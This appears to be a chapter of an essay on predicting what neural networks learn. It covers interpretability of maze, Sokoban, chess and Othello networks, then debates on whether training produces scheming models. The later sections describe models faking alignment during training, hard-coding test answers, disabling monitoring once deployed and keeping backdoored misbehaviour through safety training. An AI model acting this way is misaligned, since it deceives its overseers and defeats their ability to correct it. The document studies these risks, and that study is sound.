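The belief-state forecasts used no measure of simplicity. Shai and colleagues knew the process that generated the data, worked out what an optimal predictor must keep track of, and assumed that training would come close to optimal. A simplicity bias may help explain features that optimality does not determine, such as why the network represents beliefs linearly. It might also lead a network to discard information it does not need. The experiments do not test whether networks discard such information, because a linear readout can find the belief even if the network also stores every past symbol.

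In the regression experiments, by contrast, researchers derived two candidate strategies from optimality, but optimality alone would always have predicted memorization. A bias towards something simpler is therefore a natural explanation for the networks that generalized. Researchers used the bias only to predict which of these two strategies a network would learn, and they measured its strength on networks like those whose behaviour they wanted to predict. Someone with only the Python programs and an untrained network could have predicted that more tasks would favour generalization, but not where the switch would occur.

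Neither method transfers easily to language models, because nobody has a hidden Markov model of English text. Shai and colleagues point out that the belief states for natural language would need more dimensions than a residual stream has. A language model would have to compress them, and knowing how to predict optimally with unlimited memory is not enough to work out which parts it would keep.

Researchers can still search large models for such geometry. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a method that looks for groups of features whose activity fills a triangle or its higher-dimensional equivalent. Such a shape can also arise when several features cover different parts of one variable, so the researchers tested whether positions within it predicted the model's behaviour and whether altering them changed that behaviour. Only one group passed both tests,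 and the researchers call their findings preliminary. They also had to interpret what the group's corners might represent after finding it, whereas the corners in Mess3 were hidden states that the experimenters had programmed.

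## Game-playing networks: did training produce search?

The compression argument predicts search most directly for networks that must reach a goal in thousands of different layouts. Researchers have since examined the inner workings of several game-playing networks and found that some build plans, while others combine many local rules. In one case, outsiders recorded forecasts of what the researchers would find.

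### Forecasts about a maze network

Langosco and colleagues trained a network by reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights to increase reward rather than to match given answers. The network takes a picture of a maze as input and steers a mouse, which starts at the bottom left and earns a reward for reaching a piece of cheese. The network has 15 convolutional layers, 3.5 million parameters and no memory from one move to the next. During training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right, so "go to the cheese" and "go to the top right" led to much the same behaviour.

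Alex Turner, who writes online as TurnTrout, led a team that studied this network. Before the team published its findings in March 2023, he described the training in *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results* and asked readers for forecasts. Some questions were about behaviour, such as which features of a maze would make the mouse go for the cheese. Others were about the network's internals, such as how few activations one would have to edit to send the mouse to a chosen square.

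One question came close to the claim about consequentialist reasoning. It asked readers to divide their confidence among three descriptions of the network's goals:

| Forecaster | A single objective, over which the network plans | Several goals, active in different contexts | Something weirder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 40% | 50% |
| 2 | 0.5% | no number given | 99% |
| 3 | 10% | 60% | 30% |
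| 4 | 10% | 20% | 70% |
| 5 | 80% | 15% | 5% |

Forecaster 1 had already talked to the team about its results. Forecaster 5 had studied a similar network trained on another game, and may have answered after the team published.

Turner, Mini and colleagues (2023) reported these findings in an online post, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*. A later paper with the same title, by Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), added more measurements. Both conclude that the network has no single goal. In about 5,000 mazes where the mouse had to choose between a path to the cheese and a path to the top right, it reached the cheese 71.4% of the time. Three distances predicted the outcome with 82.4% accuracy: from the cheese to the top-right corner, from the fork to the cheese along the path, and from the fork to the cheese in a straight line. In some mazes the mouse went to neither.

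Four of the five forecasters were therefore right to give the single objective little weight. It is less clear whether "several goals" or "something weirder" was the better forecast. The team had expected one goal for the cheese and one for the corner, and at first treated mazes that didn't fit as exceptions. In its post, the team calls this a mistake and describes the network's goals as richer than those two.

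Forecaster 1 reasoned explicitly from simplicity, and thought the simplest algorithm was to head right in general and go to the cheese when close to it, perhaps with a sharp cutoff at about five squares. The mouse showed both tendencies but no sharp cutoff. In one maze it stood three squares from the cheese and went to the corner, and the team later found that the effect of distance was fairly smooth. Forecaster 4 gave a 90% probability that cheese nearer the corner would attract the mouse more, and the cheese's distance from the corner turned out to be the strongest influence. Turner had predicted that straight-line distance would matter even after allowing for path length. The first analysis supported his prediction, but in a second batch of 10,000 runs, leaving out straight-line distance did not make the predictions worse.

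### Steering the mouse with one number

Halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations laid over the maze. Mini and colleagues saw that eleven of them had high values wherever the cheese was. To test whether these channels carry the cheese's position, they replaced the channels' activity with activity from a different maze. This changed the most likely move at the fork in 11% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, and in 40% when it was in a different place.

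Setting one of the 32,768 activations (about 0.003%) to a high value could draw the mouse to the matching part of the maze. The forecasters had given a probability of between 1% and 40% that editing 0.01% of activations could steer the mouse to a range of destinations in at least three quarters of mazes, and Forecaster 1 had given a 75% probability that this was impossible. The edit worked well towards the upper right but less reliably elsewhere, so the result did not clearly support either view. Moving the real cheese had a stronger effect than any edit, which suggests that the network also tracks the cheese in ways the team had not found.

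A reader of the post asked why the team described such a channel as part of the network's motivation, when it might just record where the cheese is. Turner replied that any motivation must eventually reduce to simple operations like this one. He may be right, but the reader's point matters for prediction, because a network could represent the cheese's position in the same way whether its later layers searched for a route or applied rules of thumb. The team said it did not yet understand how the later layers use these channels. The forecasting question combined two claims, that the network has one objective and that it plans. The evidence counts against the first claim but does little to settle the second.

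The training mazes could also explain the finding of several goals, and this explanation has little to do with search. The mazes varied in size and layout, but the cheese was always in the same region, so the reward did little to separate the goal of reaching the cheese from the goal of reaching the corner. Some critics add that the network may be too weak for us to learn much from it about more capable agents. Turner answers that it reached the cheese in nearly every training maze, and that a version with a quarter of the channels in each layer did too.

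### Plans in a box-pushing game

Sokoban requires more foresight. The player moves around a walled grid and must push every box onto a target. Boxes can't be pulled, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, which can make the puzzle unsolvable. In general, Sokoban is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with memory that grows as a power of the problem's size.

In 2019, Guez and colleagues introduced a network for such games, the deep repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC. Its memory is a stack of grids laid over the board. Each layer updates every square by the same rule, using the contents of that square and its neighbours. The most studied version has three layers and runs through them three times before each move, for nine sequential steps of computation, and carries its memory over to the next move. The designers built in no game simulator or search procedure, but the network solves more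 levels if it gets extra time before its first move, which suggested that it might be planning.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the plans themselves. They count an agent as planning if it forms sequences of possible future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence what it does. They guessed that the network would store a plan square by square, because a move in Sokoban affects only neighbouring squares and the network's memory has the same layout as the board. For each square, they looked for the direction from which the player will next step onto it and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it, with "never" as a possible value for each.

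The test used linear probes, classifiers that read the 32 numbers the network stores for a square in one of its layers. Each probe has a list of 32 weights for each of the five possible answers and picks the answer with the highest weighted sum. The probes read both pieces of information much more easily from these stored numbers than from the board itself. Drawn as arrows, their answers usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. When the researchers made the player stand still for the first five moves, the arrows predicted its later moves more accurately.

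A probe can find information that a network never uses, so Bush and colleagues also changed the plans. They built levels with a short route and a long one, where the network normally takes the short one. Then they added the probe's own weights to the memory g of chosen squares,

g′ = g + w,

using the weights for "never" on the short route and the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. In the last layer, this made the player walk the long way in 98.8% of cases and push a box the long way in 80.6%. With random weights of similar size, the rates were 27.8% and 4.1%. The effect on boxes was weaker in the first layer, at 56.2% against 31.5%.

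This is strong evidence that the network forms plans and acts on them. The evidence that it evaluates them is weaker, because it consists mainly of examples. In one, the arrows first trace an obvious route that is blocked, then change to a longer one that works. Comparing the predicted outcomes of two complete plans could produce this change, but so could a local rule that erases any path that runs into a wall.

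### How the weights build a plan

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, explained much of the process from the weights of another DRC network, trained on ten-by-ten boards. They found that many individual channels already hold the plan, so no probe is necessary. A high value at some square in a "push right" channel, for instance, means that the network will push a box right when it is on that square. The network builds the plan as follows:

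1. Weights that respond to boxes, targets and the player start short pieces of path next to them.
2. Other weights, the plan extension kernels, lengthen each piece by one square at a time, forwards from a box and backwards from a target. The weights for going straight on are larger than those for turning, so paths turn mainly when they cannot continue.
3. Walls and other obstacles put negative values into the channels. The same kernels carry these values back along the path, which erases its last few steps and lets another path take over.
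4. Where pieces of path conflict, the stronger suppresses the weaker.

In an idealized case, a box is six squares to the left of its target, so the network has to push it right from six squares in a row. The first and last of these squares become active at the start. One round of extension adds the second and fifth, and another adds the middle two, which completes the path in two rounds. Extending the path from the box alone would have taken five rounds.

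To check that these channels hold the plan, Taufeeque and colleagues erased what the channels had stored from earlier moves, but let the network recompute their values from the current board. Erasing the 59 channels that hold paths in this way cut the share of solved levels by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%, while erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels cut it by 41.3%, so the difference isn't just due to the number of channels. The researchers also used their account of how the network plans to improve it. Multiplying the plan extension kernels by 1.4 stabilized longer paths, and the network then solved a level on a 40-by-40 board. Four networks trained from other random starts had similar channels and kernels.

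Whether this is search depends on the definition. The process resembles the breadth-first flood described earlier, run from both ends at once, and the kernels encode how each push changes a box's position, which is part of a model of the game. The definition in *Risks from Learned Optimization* fits less well, because the DRC network seems to grow and prune a single set of paths instead of comparing several plans. The account includes no step that scores each complete plan, and the goal of putting boxes on targets appears only in the weights that start paths at boxes and targets. The test of swapping one goal for another gives a mixed result. The same network will plan for any arrangement of targets, but making it push boxes into corners would probably require changing the weights that start the paths.

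A DRC network also uses the same small set of weights at every square and in every round, so the objection that every round of a search needs its own weights does not apply to it. The engineers built in this repetition, so training only had to find a rule for extending a path by one square, which is enough for paths of many lengths.

### Looking ahead in chess

Chess is harder to solve in this way because each move changes which moves are possible later. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied the network that suggests moves in the program Leela Chess Zero. The full program also uses a tree search, but the researchers switched it off and had the network choose a move in one pass. They selected puzzles that this network solved but a weaker one did not.

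The network is a transformer with one position for each square of the board. For each puzzle, Jenner and colleagues made a slightly altered version and copied the network's activity from it into the original, one square at a time, to see which squares most affected the choice of move. The square where the player would move after the opponent's reply had an unusually large effect. A small probe could also predict the best move two turns ahead from the network's activity with 92% accuracy, in positions where the network rated one line of play as clearly best.

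A network can represent a later move without planning. Bush and colleagues note that this study does not investigate a wider capacity to plan. The network might recognize a familiar combination, including its later moves, without comparing it with any alternative. However, Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, reported signs that the network looks up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line of play, though this behaviour varied greatly from position to position.

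*Iterative Inference in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) reads out the move the network ranks highest after each layer. On some puzzles, the middle layers reach the right solution and later layers replace it, apparently because the final layers favour safer moves. A search that kept the best plan found so far would not do this. The network seems to combine some look-ahead with general preferences about good chess, and those preferences can override the look-ahead.

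Leela's training also makes look-ahead less surprising. The network learns to predict the moves that the program's tree search prefers, so it is an amortized optimizer in Millidge's sense, trained on the results of a direct optimizer. Someone who knew this could have predicted, without assuming anything about simplicity, that representing later moves would lower the loss.

### Many small rules for Othello

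Othello provides a contrast because its rules are short. A player places a disc so that it traps a line of the opponent's discs, and the trapped discs change colour. Li and colleagues trained a transformer on lists of moves to predict which moves were legal next, and found that its activity contained the state of the board. A compact program would track the board by applying one rule at every square in every direction.

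*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024) concludes that the transformer probably works out the board with many independent rules, each for a small part of it. For example, one neuron responds when a player has just moved to square A4 and the next two squares in the row are occupied. It marks squares in that row as belonging to that player, but does not apply the same rule elsewhere on the board. The report presents this conclusion as a best guess and does not rule out that the network has also learned a compact algorithm.

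The Othello result is some evidence against the premise that training favours short programs. It is weaker evidence against the prediction of search, because the network only had to list legal moves, which doesn't require searching for good ones. Architecture again explains part of the result. A convolutional network applies a rule learned in one place across the whole board, but the Othello transformer received each square as a separate symbol and had to learn from examples that a row at the top works like a row at the bottom. For that architecture, one general rule may not be much simpler than many local ones.

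### Orbits without Newton's law

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked a similar question about physics in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* They trained a transformer on the paths of planets in simulated solar systems, and it learned to predict later positions accurately. By Newton's law, the force between two bodies is

F = Gm₁m₂/r²,

where G is a constant, the m's are the masses and r is the distance between them. If the network had organized its predictions around this law, a little further training should be enough for it to predict forces in new cases.

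After fine-tuning on forces, the network's predictions did not generalize as Newton's law of gravitation requires. The researchers used a program to find the formula that best described those predictions, and it returned a different nonsensical formula for each sample of solar systems. In a related result for Othello, networks fine-tuned to reconstruct the board often produced a wrong board that had the same legal moves as the right one.

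Vafa and colleagues infer that such networks learn rules of thumb specific to their task. The orbit experiment supports this, but there may have been little reason to expect Newton's law. A planet that orbits a single sun follows an ellipse, which one can continue from its earlier points without calculating a force. The belief-state experiments succeeded because the researchers first worked out what a predictor needs to keep track of. For orbits, that includes the planet's position and the shape of its path, but not necessarily the force on it. Still, the law is a very compact summary of all the systems, so a bias towards compact programs might have favoured it. If training had such a bias here, it was too weak to produce the law when something else predicted well enough.

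### A theorem about general agents

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that an agent which can achieve a wide enough range of goals must contain a model of its environment. The theorem makes these assumptions:

- The environment has finitely many states, and the agent can see which one it is in. The probabilities with which actions lead from one state to another do not change, and the agent can eventually get from any state to any other.
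- The agent receives a goal as part of its input. Goals can be sequences of up to n simpler goals, or a choice between two such sequences.
- For every such goal, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

The proof is a procedure for extracting the model. To estimate the probability p that action a in state s leads to state s′, we tell the agent to try a in s ten times and give it a choice of two goals. It can aim to reach s′ at most r times or more than r times, and its first action must show which it has chosen. A competent agent picks the more likely outcome, so we can estimate p by varying r and seeing where the agent's choice changes.

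If p is 0.3, the chance of arriving at most twice in ten tries is 38%, and the chance of arriving at most three times is 65%. The agent should therefore bet on "more than r" when r is 2 and on "at most r" when r is 3. Because the bet changes at r = 3, the estimate of p is 3/10, or 0.3. An agent that is guaranteed more than 62% of the best possible chance of success must get both bets right. More tries give a more precise estimate, since for a perfect agent the error is always less than 1/n, where n is the number of tries.

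This procedure uses only the agent's choices, and it shows that the transition probabilities can be worked out from them. The result depends only on the function from states and goals to actions, so a huge table with an entry for every combination of state and goal would pass the same test, as would an agent that searches with an explicit simulator. "Contains a world model" therefore means that the transition probabilities can be recovered from behaviour, not that the network has a component that represents them or uses them when choosing. Taufeeque and colleagues established the stronger claim for part of Sokoban by finding the effects of pushes in the weights.

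The assumption about goals also excludes most of the networks discussed here. The maze and Sokoban agents each learned one kind of task and can't be given a goal such as making something happen at most three times out of ten. Richens and colleagues prove that the conclusion can fail for agents that only pursue immediate outcomes. An agent that could handle long goals of every kind would need something more compact than a table, but as with the compression argument, predicting that it would use search requires further premises about what training finds.

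### What separated the cases

The Sokoban network comes closest to search, and both its architecture and its training favoured that outcome. It applies the same weights repeatedly, and its memory has the same layout as the board. Its levels place boxes and targets in new arrangements, and one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The maze network had neither memory nor repeated layers, and the cheese it had to reach hardly moved during training. The Othello transformer's architecture did not make it treat different parts of the board alike, and it had no goal to plan for.

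Repeated computation can't be strictly necessary for planning, since Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a Sokoban agent with an ordinary feed-forward architecture, and in a DRC agent that runs through its layers only once per move. Computation time does seem to affect how useful the plans are. During the first 50 million steps of training, the network's plans became readable at about the same time as it began to benefit from extra moves for computation. Task diversity has better experimental support, from work on graph search in which researchers changed the training examples and kept the architecture fixed. The game-playing networks differ in too many ways for us to tell which difference was decisive.

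Bush and colleagues correctly predicted how the Sokoban network would represent its plans before they trained any probes. They already had behavioural evidence that it planned, so they did not have to predict whether it would search. They reasoned from the game's local rules and the match between the network's memory and the board, and did not use any measure of simplicity. A harder test would be to take an untrained architecture and a new game, and predict before training whether the network will learn to grow paths, recognize patterns or score complete plans.

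## Predicting an AI's goals from simplicity: the dispute over scheming

Forecasts about goals are the most ambitious of the five grades of prediction. The most disputed is that training will tend to produce schemers, models that behave well in training in order to pursue other goals later. Hubinger (2022) argued in *How likely is deceptive alignment?* that scheming is the default outcome of training sufficiently capable models. He distinguishes it from ordinary dishonesty, in which a language model may, for example, repeat a common programming mistake for no further purpose, although it could write the correct code.

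A schemer does whatever its trainers reward, so in training it behaves the same as a well-meaning model. Hubinger concludes that inductive biases must determine which of the two training produces, just as they determine whether a network uses colour or shape when both predict the label. He admits that "we don't understand machine learning (ML) inductive biases very well", so he makes the argument twice, once assuming high path dependence and once assuming low. He leans slightly towards low, citing grokking and the agreement between SGD and random sampling, but he counts the varied results of the BERT runs as evidence for high path dependence.

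### Three models that behave alike

Hubinger assumes that training is so varied, and contains so many examples designed to catch mistakes, that a model can do well only if it fully understands what its trainers want. Three kinds of model could meet this condition:

- An internally aligned model has the trainers' objective built in as its own goal.
- A corrigibly aligned model has the goal of finding out what the trainers want and doing it.
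- A deceptively aligned model has some other long-term goal. It does what the trainers want because training would otherwise change it, and it expects a chance to pursue its own goal later.

### If the path of training matters

Early in training, a model picks up proxies, which are rough stand-ins for what the trainers want. If the gold coin in a video game always lies at the right-hand edge, for example, an agent may learn to run right instead of looking for the coin. The model also learns about the world, and eventually about its own training. Hubinger compares how SGD could turn this model into each of the three kinds:

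1. To make it internally aligned, SGD would have to perfect the proxies before the model understood its training. He thinks this unlikely, because each further correction to a proxy brings a smaller improvement, while learning about the world usually pays better.
2. To make it corrigibly aligned, SGD would replace the proxies with a pointer to the model's own knowledge of what the trainers want. But many pointers are slightly wrong. A duckling that takes the first thing it sees for its mother has a simple pointer, which fails if a human hatched it.
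3. To make it deceptively aligned, SGD would only have to stretch the proxies over a longer time. A model that wants gold coins for ever, and knows how training works, can reason that it should play along for now.

From then on, anything the model learns about what its trainers want improves its behaviour at once. Its performance no longer depends on what its goal is, so training does little to correct the goal. Hubinger expects SGD to take this route because it is short and improves performance immediately.

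Nobody has measured the length of any of these routes. SGD must also be able to follow the deceptive route in small steps, so a slightly longer-term goal must already make the model comply with training slightly more. Hubinger expects the argument to apply less to pre-training, in which a language model only learns to predict text, because that objective is simple enough for SGD to get right early in training.

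### If only the finished algorithm matters

When path dependence is low, one can compare the three finished algorithms directly. Hubinger measures simplicity by the length of the code needed to write an algorithm down, and treats each model as having three parts:

complexity = world model + optimization procedure + objective.

All three kinds of model need the same knowledge of the world and an equally good way of finding plans, so they differ only in the last term. This goes a step beyond the compression argument of 2019, which predicted search but left its objective open. With invented numbers, the objectives might compare like this:

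| Kind of model | What the objective has to specify | Simple task | Complicated task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internally aligned | everything the trainers want | 20 bits | 5,000 bits |
| Corrigibly aligned | where to find out what they want | 40 bits | 300 bits |
| Deceptively aligned | any goal that reaches far into the future | 30 bits | 30 bits |

The deceptive model's objective doesn't get longer as the task gets more complicated, because the model works out at run time what the trainers want. So if training favours short algorithms strongly enough, it should produce schemers once the task is complicated enough.

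A preference for short running time favours the other two kinds, since a schemer has to reason from its own goal to good behaviour. Hubinger doubts this will help much. He points to a translation experiment in which the smallest models able to fit the training data did worst on new text, and infers that a strong preference for speed would make models generalize badly. But the experiment varied the size of the models' internal representation, which affects both the number of parameters and the amount of computation, so it is weak evidence about speed in particular.

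He also expects real models to be a mixture of the three kinds, and he leaves open how large the schemer's advantage is. He thinks a modest change to training might overcome an advantage of 10 bits, but one of 10,000 bits might require a fundamentally different way of training.

### What a simpler goal saves

Carlsmith tries to estimate this advantage in parameters, using Hubinger's three-part picture although he doubts it. A schemer has to reason about why reward is useful to it and when to stop behaving well, and this reasoning may take up parameters as well as time. The trainers' objective might also be quite simple, such as collecting gold coins.

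He first estimates how many parameters a model needs to represent a concept such as honesty. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters, uses at most 1% of them for such concepts, and represents at least 10,000 of these concepts. Each concept then takes at most a million parameters on average. A schemer whose goal took only one parameter would save at most 999,999 parameters, about a millionth of the model, by leaving honesty out of its goal.

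But a schemer still needs the concept of honesty, because it has to know what its trainers mean by it in order to imitate it. It saves only the parameters needed to turn a concept it already has into a goal. In Hubinger's terms, these parameters encode a pointer to the concept, and it is unclear why pointing to a complicated concept should take more of them than pointing to a simple one. Carlsmith imagines a numbered database in which simple concepts come first. If pleasure were entry 15 and the Japanese aesthetic ideal of wabi-sabi were entry 125,355, the numbers would take about 4 and 17 bits to write.

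A 50-bit number is enough to identify any entry in a database of 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) concepts. Suppose a model uses such a number as a pointer to its goal, with one parameter per bit. If the simplest goal that would make a model well-behaved without scheming has a pointer of roughly average length, a schemer saves at most about 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of a trillion-parameter model. Carlsmith concludes that schemers probably can have simpler goals, other things being equal, but that the difference may be very small.

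### Fifty parameters or a quadrillion to one

Whether 50 parameters are negligible depends on why training favours simplicity. The explanation Carlsmith finds most convincing is that a compact algorithm leaves parameters free for other work, which earns the model more reward. If he is right, the 50 parameters are negligible, because that many extra would hardly improve a model with a trillion.

A prior over algorithms could work very differently. Carlsmith understands Hubinger to assume that SGD selects models with a probability that depends on their simplicity, and declines to assume this himself. If every additional bit halves an algorithm's probability, the size of the rest of the model makes no difference, and a saving of 50 bits gives odds of about 10¹⁵ to 1. Weaker forms of the bias give quite different answers:

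| How probability falls with length | Odds in favour of an algorithm 50 bits shorter |
|---|---|
| It halves with every bit | about 10¹⁵ to 1 |
| It halves with every ten bits | 32 to 1 |
| It halves each time the square root of the total length grows by one, in a model of 10¹² bits | 1.00002 to 1 |

The last row has the form that Wurgaft and colleagues needed to describe small transformers, though its exponent of one half is only illustrative. They found that halving the probability with every extra bit penalized complexity far too severely. Because their experiments covered toy tasks, they don't establish which row applies to a large language model, and no other experiment in this literature does either.

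Even the strongest simplicity bias settles which kind of model training produces only if the models fit the training data equally well. A two-part code counts the bits needed to encode the data using the model as well as the bits needed to describe the model. A saving of 50 bits, spread over a trillion training tokens, is 5 × 10⁻¹¹ bits per token. If a schemer's extra reasoning made its predictions worse by more than that on average, the advantage would disappear. Hubinger's assumption that all three kinds of model perform perfectly rules this out, but real training runs stop well short of perfect performance.

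### Goals unrelated to training

A strong preference for simple goals also implies something few people believe. Suppose that "maximize hydrogen" is the simplest long-term goal a model could have. Carlsmith points out that if SGD selects strongly for simplicity, and the path training takes doesn't affect the result, training should produce a model with that goal, even if every training task was about gold coins. Most stories about schemers instead give them goals that grew out of training, such as gathering gold forever.

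One could reply that concepts used often in training become simpler to turn into goals. But this would also make the goals of well-behaved models simpler, because training uses the trainers' objective and the reward most of all.

The stories about high and low path dependence are also hard to reconcile. In the high path dependence story, a model starts to scheme, and its goal is then safe from further change. In the low path dependence story, SGD keeps replacing goals with simpler ones. A model that expected this would gain little by playing along with training, since its current goal would not survive anyway. Carlsmith reports Hubinger's answer, which is that the model could reason that its goal might turn out to be the one the inductive biases favour. Carlsmith doesn't see why a model would think so if it could tell that its goal was not the simplest.

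Carlsmith also questions why a bias that helps with prediction should extend to goals. Training may favour simple patterns because patterns in the world are mostly simple. That would explain a preference for simple beliefs, but not for simple goals, unless there are true goals for a model to discover.

### Counting functions

A related argument relies on the number of possible models of each kind instead of description length. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) describes the general form: if a space contains many more Xs than Ys, we should expect Xs unless we have a strong reason to expect Ys. Applied to scheming, the argument is that almost any long-term goal can motivate a model to pretend to be aligned during training, whereas a model that behaves well for other reasons needs a fairly specific goal, so there are more schemers for SGD to find.

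Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, answer with a parallel argument about overfitting. A network that generalizes has to compute a fairly specific function, while one that overfits can do anything on new inputs. There are more ways to overfit, so by the same reasoning SGD should nearly always produce networks that do.

Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so there are 19,999 to the power of 100 million ways to assign answers. About 10^430,096,561 of these get every training problem right. Nearly all of them are useless on new problems, yet the trained network generalized, even though networks are able to overfit. Goldstein and colleagues rewarded networks for failing on new examples, and the resulting networks were nearly perfect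 on the training examples and no better than chance on new ones. Many lay close, in parameter space, to the good solutions that SGD normally finds.

Belrose and Pope trace the mistake to the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every outcome when nothing is known to favour any of them. The probabilities depend on how the outcomes are divided. For a die roll, the principle gives a six a probability of one sixth if the outcomes are the six faces, but one half if they are "six" and "not six".

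### Counting programs

In the discussion that followed the essay, Hubinger agreed that counting functions is a mistake, but replied that a valid count has to be over algorithms or parameter settings. Many more programs or parameter settings compute a simple function than a complex one, because the parts that the simple function doesn't need can take any value.

For the addition problems, suppose a rule for addition takes 1,000 bits. A program of exactly 20,000 bits that contains the rule has 19,000 bits free, so there are 2^19,000 such programs. A program that stores the 992 answers without using the rule needs about 14,000 bits for the answers alone. That leaves at most about 6,000 bits free, so there are at most about 2^6,000 of these programs. Counting programs therefore predicts that the learner will generalize.

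In another parallel, Belrose and Pope argue that simplicity would also favour overfitting, since a network could give a constant answer everywhere outside the training set. The same calculation answers this argument, because that network would still have to store the training answers, which take longer to describe than the rule for addition.

One commenter on the essay argues that the counting and simplicity arguments for scheming are the same argument. "The goal is" takes fewer bits to write than "the goal is helpfulness". If a program specifies only the shorter phrase and the random bits that follow set the goal, almost every continuation gives a different goal. A model with any of these goals would perform well in training, provided it is capable enough to scheme for any goal.

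The parallel with overfitting does not refute this version, but critics object that it assumes that descriptions correspond to real networks. No one has shown that a network's weights behave like the unused bits of a program, or that random values for some of those weights would produce a coherent long-term goal. A sound argument would estimate how much of parameter space leads to scheming, allowing for the many settings that compute the same function. Defenders accept that nobody understands parameter space well enough to do this. Some critics conclude that the counting argument provides almost no evidence for scheming, and that anyone who had relied on it should now think scheming much less likely. They do not claim that AI is safe, and their objection does not cover systems that people deliberately train to pursue goals on their own.

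Experiments with small agents give the critics some support. Another commenter on the essay recalls that when Di Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand edge, it learned to run right. Moving the coin in a few percent of the levels was enough to make the agent seek the coin, although countless stranger rules would also have fitted those levels. But such an agent has no information about its own training and couldn't scheme, so this result is weak evidence about a model that could.

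### Are there goals to count?

Belrose and Pope also question goal realism, the view that a network's goal is a separate thing that one can count. On this view, a model has a "goal slot" whose contents explain its behaviour, and its planning machinery would work equally well with any other goal in the slot. They defend goal reductionism, the view that a network learns many habits that apply in different contexts, and that people describe some patterns in the resulting behaviour as goals.

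"Counting Arguments Provide No Evidence for AI Doom" gives an engineering reason to doubt that training would build a goal slot, a separate component that tells a general planner which goal to pursue. A planner that can serve any goal has to keep information its current goal doesn't need, and it can't take shortcuts that work only for that goal. Networks trained end to end on one task usually do better than networks assembled from reusable parts.

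Even an explicit inner objective might not act as a goal in the relevant sense. Consider a hospital system that asks a language model for many possible plans for an operation, scores each with a classifier trained to predict malpractice lawsuits, and chooses the plan with the lowest score. With more searching, this system would find plans that exploit quirks of the classifier, such as cleaning the operating room forever, rather than plans to blackmail the hospital's managers into cancelling surgery.

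The networks whose internals researchers have studied fit this account fairly well. The maze network had no single goal, and in the Sokoban network the goal appeared only in the weights that start paths at boxes and targets. But both networks are small and learned one kind of task. Planning machinery that accepts many goals is more useful in a model that has to carry out whatever instructions it receives.

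Reductionism doesn't rule out scheming either. A model that behaved well whenever it could be caught and seized control whenever it couldn't would be just as dangerous if no goal slot explained the pattern. Belrose and Pope acknowledge that their view leaves open which learned patterns will dominate in unfamiliar situations, and forecasts of scheming depend on the answer.

### Biases that might count against scheming

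Belrose and Pope also claim that the known inductive biases of neural networks make scheming less likely. Deep networks behave somewhat like collections of shallower ones, which should make long chains of reasoning hard to implement. Networks also favour low-frequency functions, whose outputs change slowly as the inputs change, whereas a schemer would have to change its behaviour completely when it noticed a subtle sign that it could get away with misbehaving. They put the probability that scheming will emerge spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

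Neither bias supports such a low figure. The limit on depth matters much less for a model that writes out its reasoning. The frequency bias, a preference for smooth functions, makes sharp changes in output harder to learn, but training overcomes it when the data require such changes. For example, language models change their answers sharply when a user adds "not" to a question, and small transformers learn modular addition, in which neighbouring inputs can have very different answers. The frequency bias might matter more for scheming, because no training example rewards the eventual change in behaviour.

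Defenders of the argument point to experiments in which researchers trained language models to misbehave on a cue, and ordinary safety training then failed to remove the behaviour from large models. This is evidence that training does not always erase deceptive reasoning once it exists. Critics reply that the researchers put the reasoning there directly, so the experiments provide little evidence about whether ordinary training would produce it, or how hard it would be to remove if it did.

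### Which motives get selected

Other accounts of an AI's motives rely less on simplicity. Mallen and Shlegeris proposed the behavioural selection model in 2025, and one of its authors restates it in *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*. The model starts from cognitive patterns, meaning whatever inside an AI drives its choices, and asks which of them cause actions that lead training to keep them. Three kinds do especially well:

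- Fitness-seekers want reward, or want to influence what the deployed system does, for its own sake.
- Schemers want that influence as a means to some other long-term goal.
- Kludges are bundles of narrower motives that happened to earn reward, such as a liking for code that passes its tests and for answers that please the user.

Suppose a model can pass a programming test by writing the expected answers directly into its code. If training rewards this, a schemer, a fitness-seeker and a kludge whose only motive is to pass tests would all do it. If the model can disable its monitoring software once it is in use, a schemer may do so to gain power and a fitness-seeker may do so to secure reward, but the kludge probably wouldn't consider it.

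If agents broke into another company's computers during a security test, mainly to find out how the test's scorer worked, we couldn't tell from the break-in what they would do when nobody was scoring them. Fitness-seekers, schemers and kludges could all show that interest in the scorer.

The selection model explains why each of these motives is a candidate but doesn't predict which one an AI will have. If all three produce the behaviour that training rewards most, selection favours them equally, and a forecaster again needs an inductive bias or knowledge of the path of training to choose between them. The follow-up adds that the model leaves out how an AI might change its motives by reflecting on them, which could be the main influence. It also predicts that motives will change during use as AI systems gain better memory and communicate more with one another, much as culture has changed human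 motives since our ancestors' time.

### Characters learned from text

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) trace an assistant's goals to the text it learned from. They work at Anthropic, the company that makes the AI assistant Claude. On their account, a language model learns during pre-training to imitate many characters, or personas, including real people, fictional heroes and imaginary robots. Later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, whose traits largely explain the behavior users see.

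This gives a rule for predicting how training will generalize. For each training example, one asks what sort of character would give that answer in that situation, and expects the Assistant to become more like that character. The rule resembles Bayes' rule:

P(character | answer) ∝ P(character) × P(answer | character).

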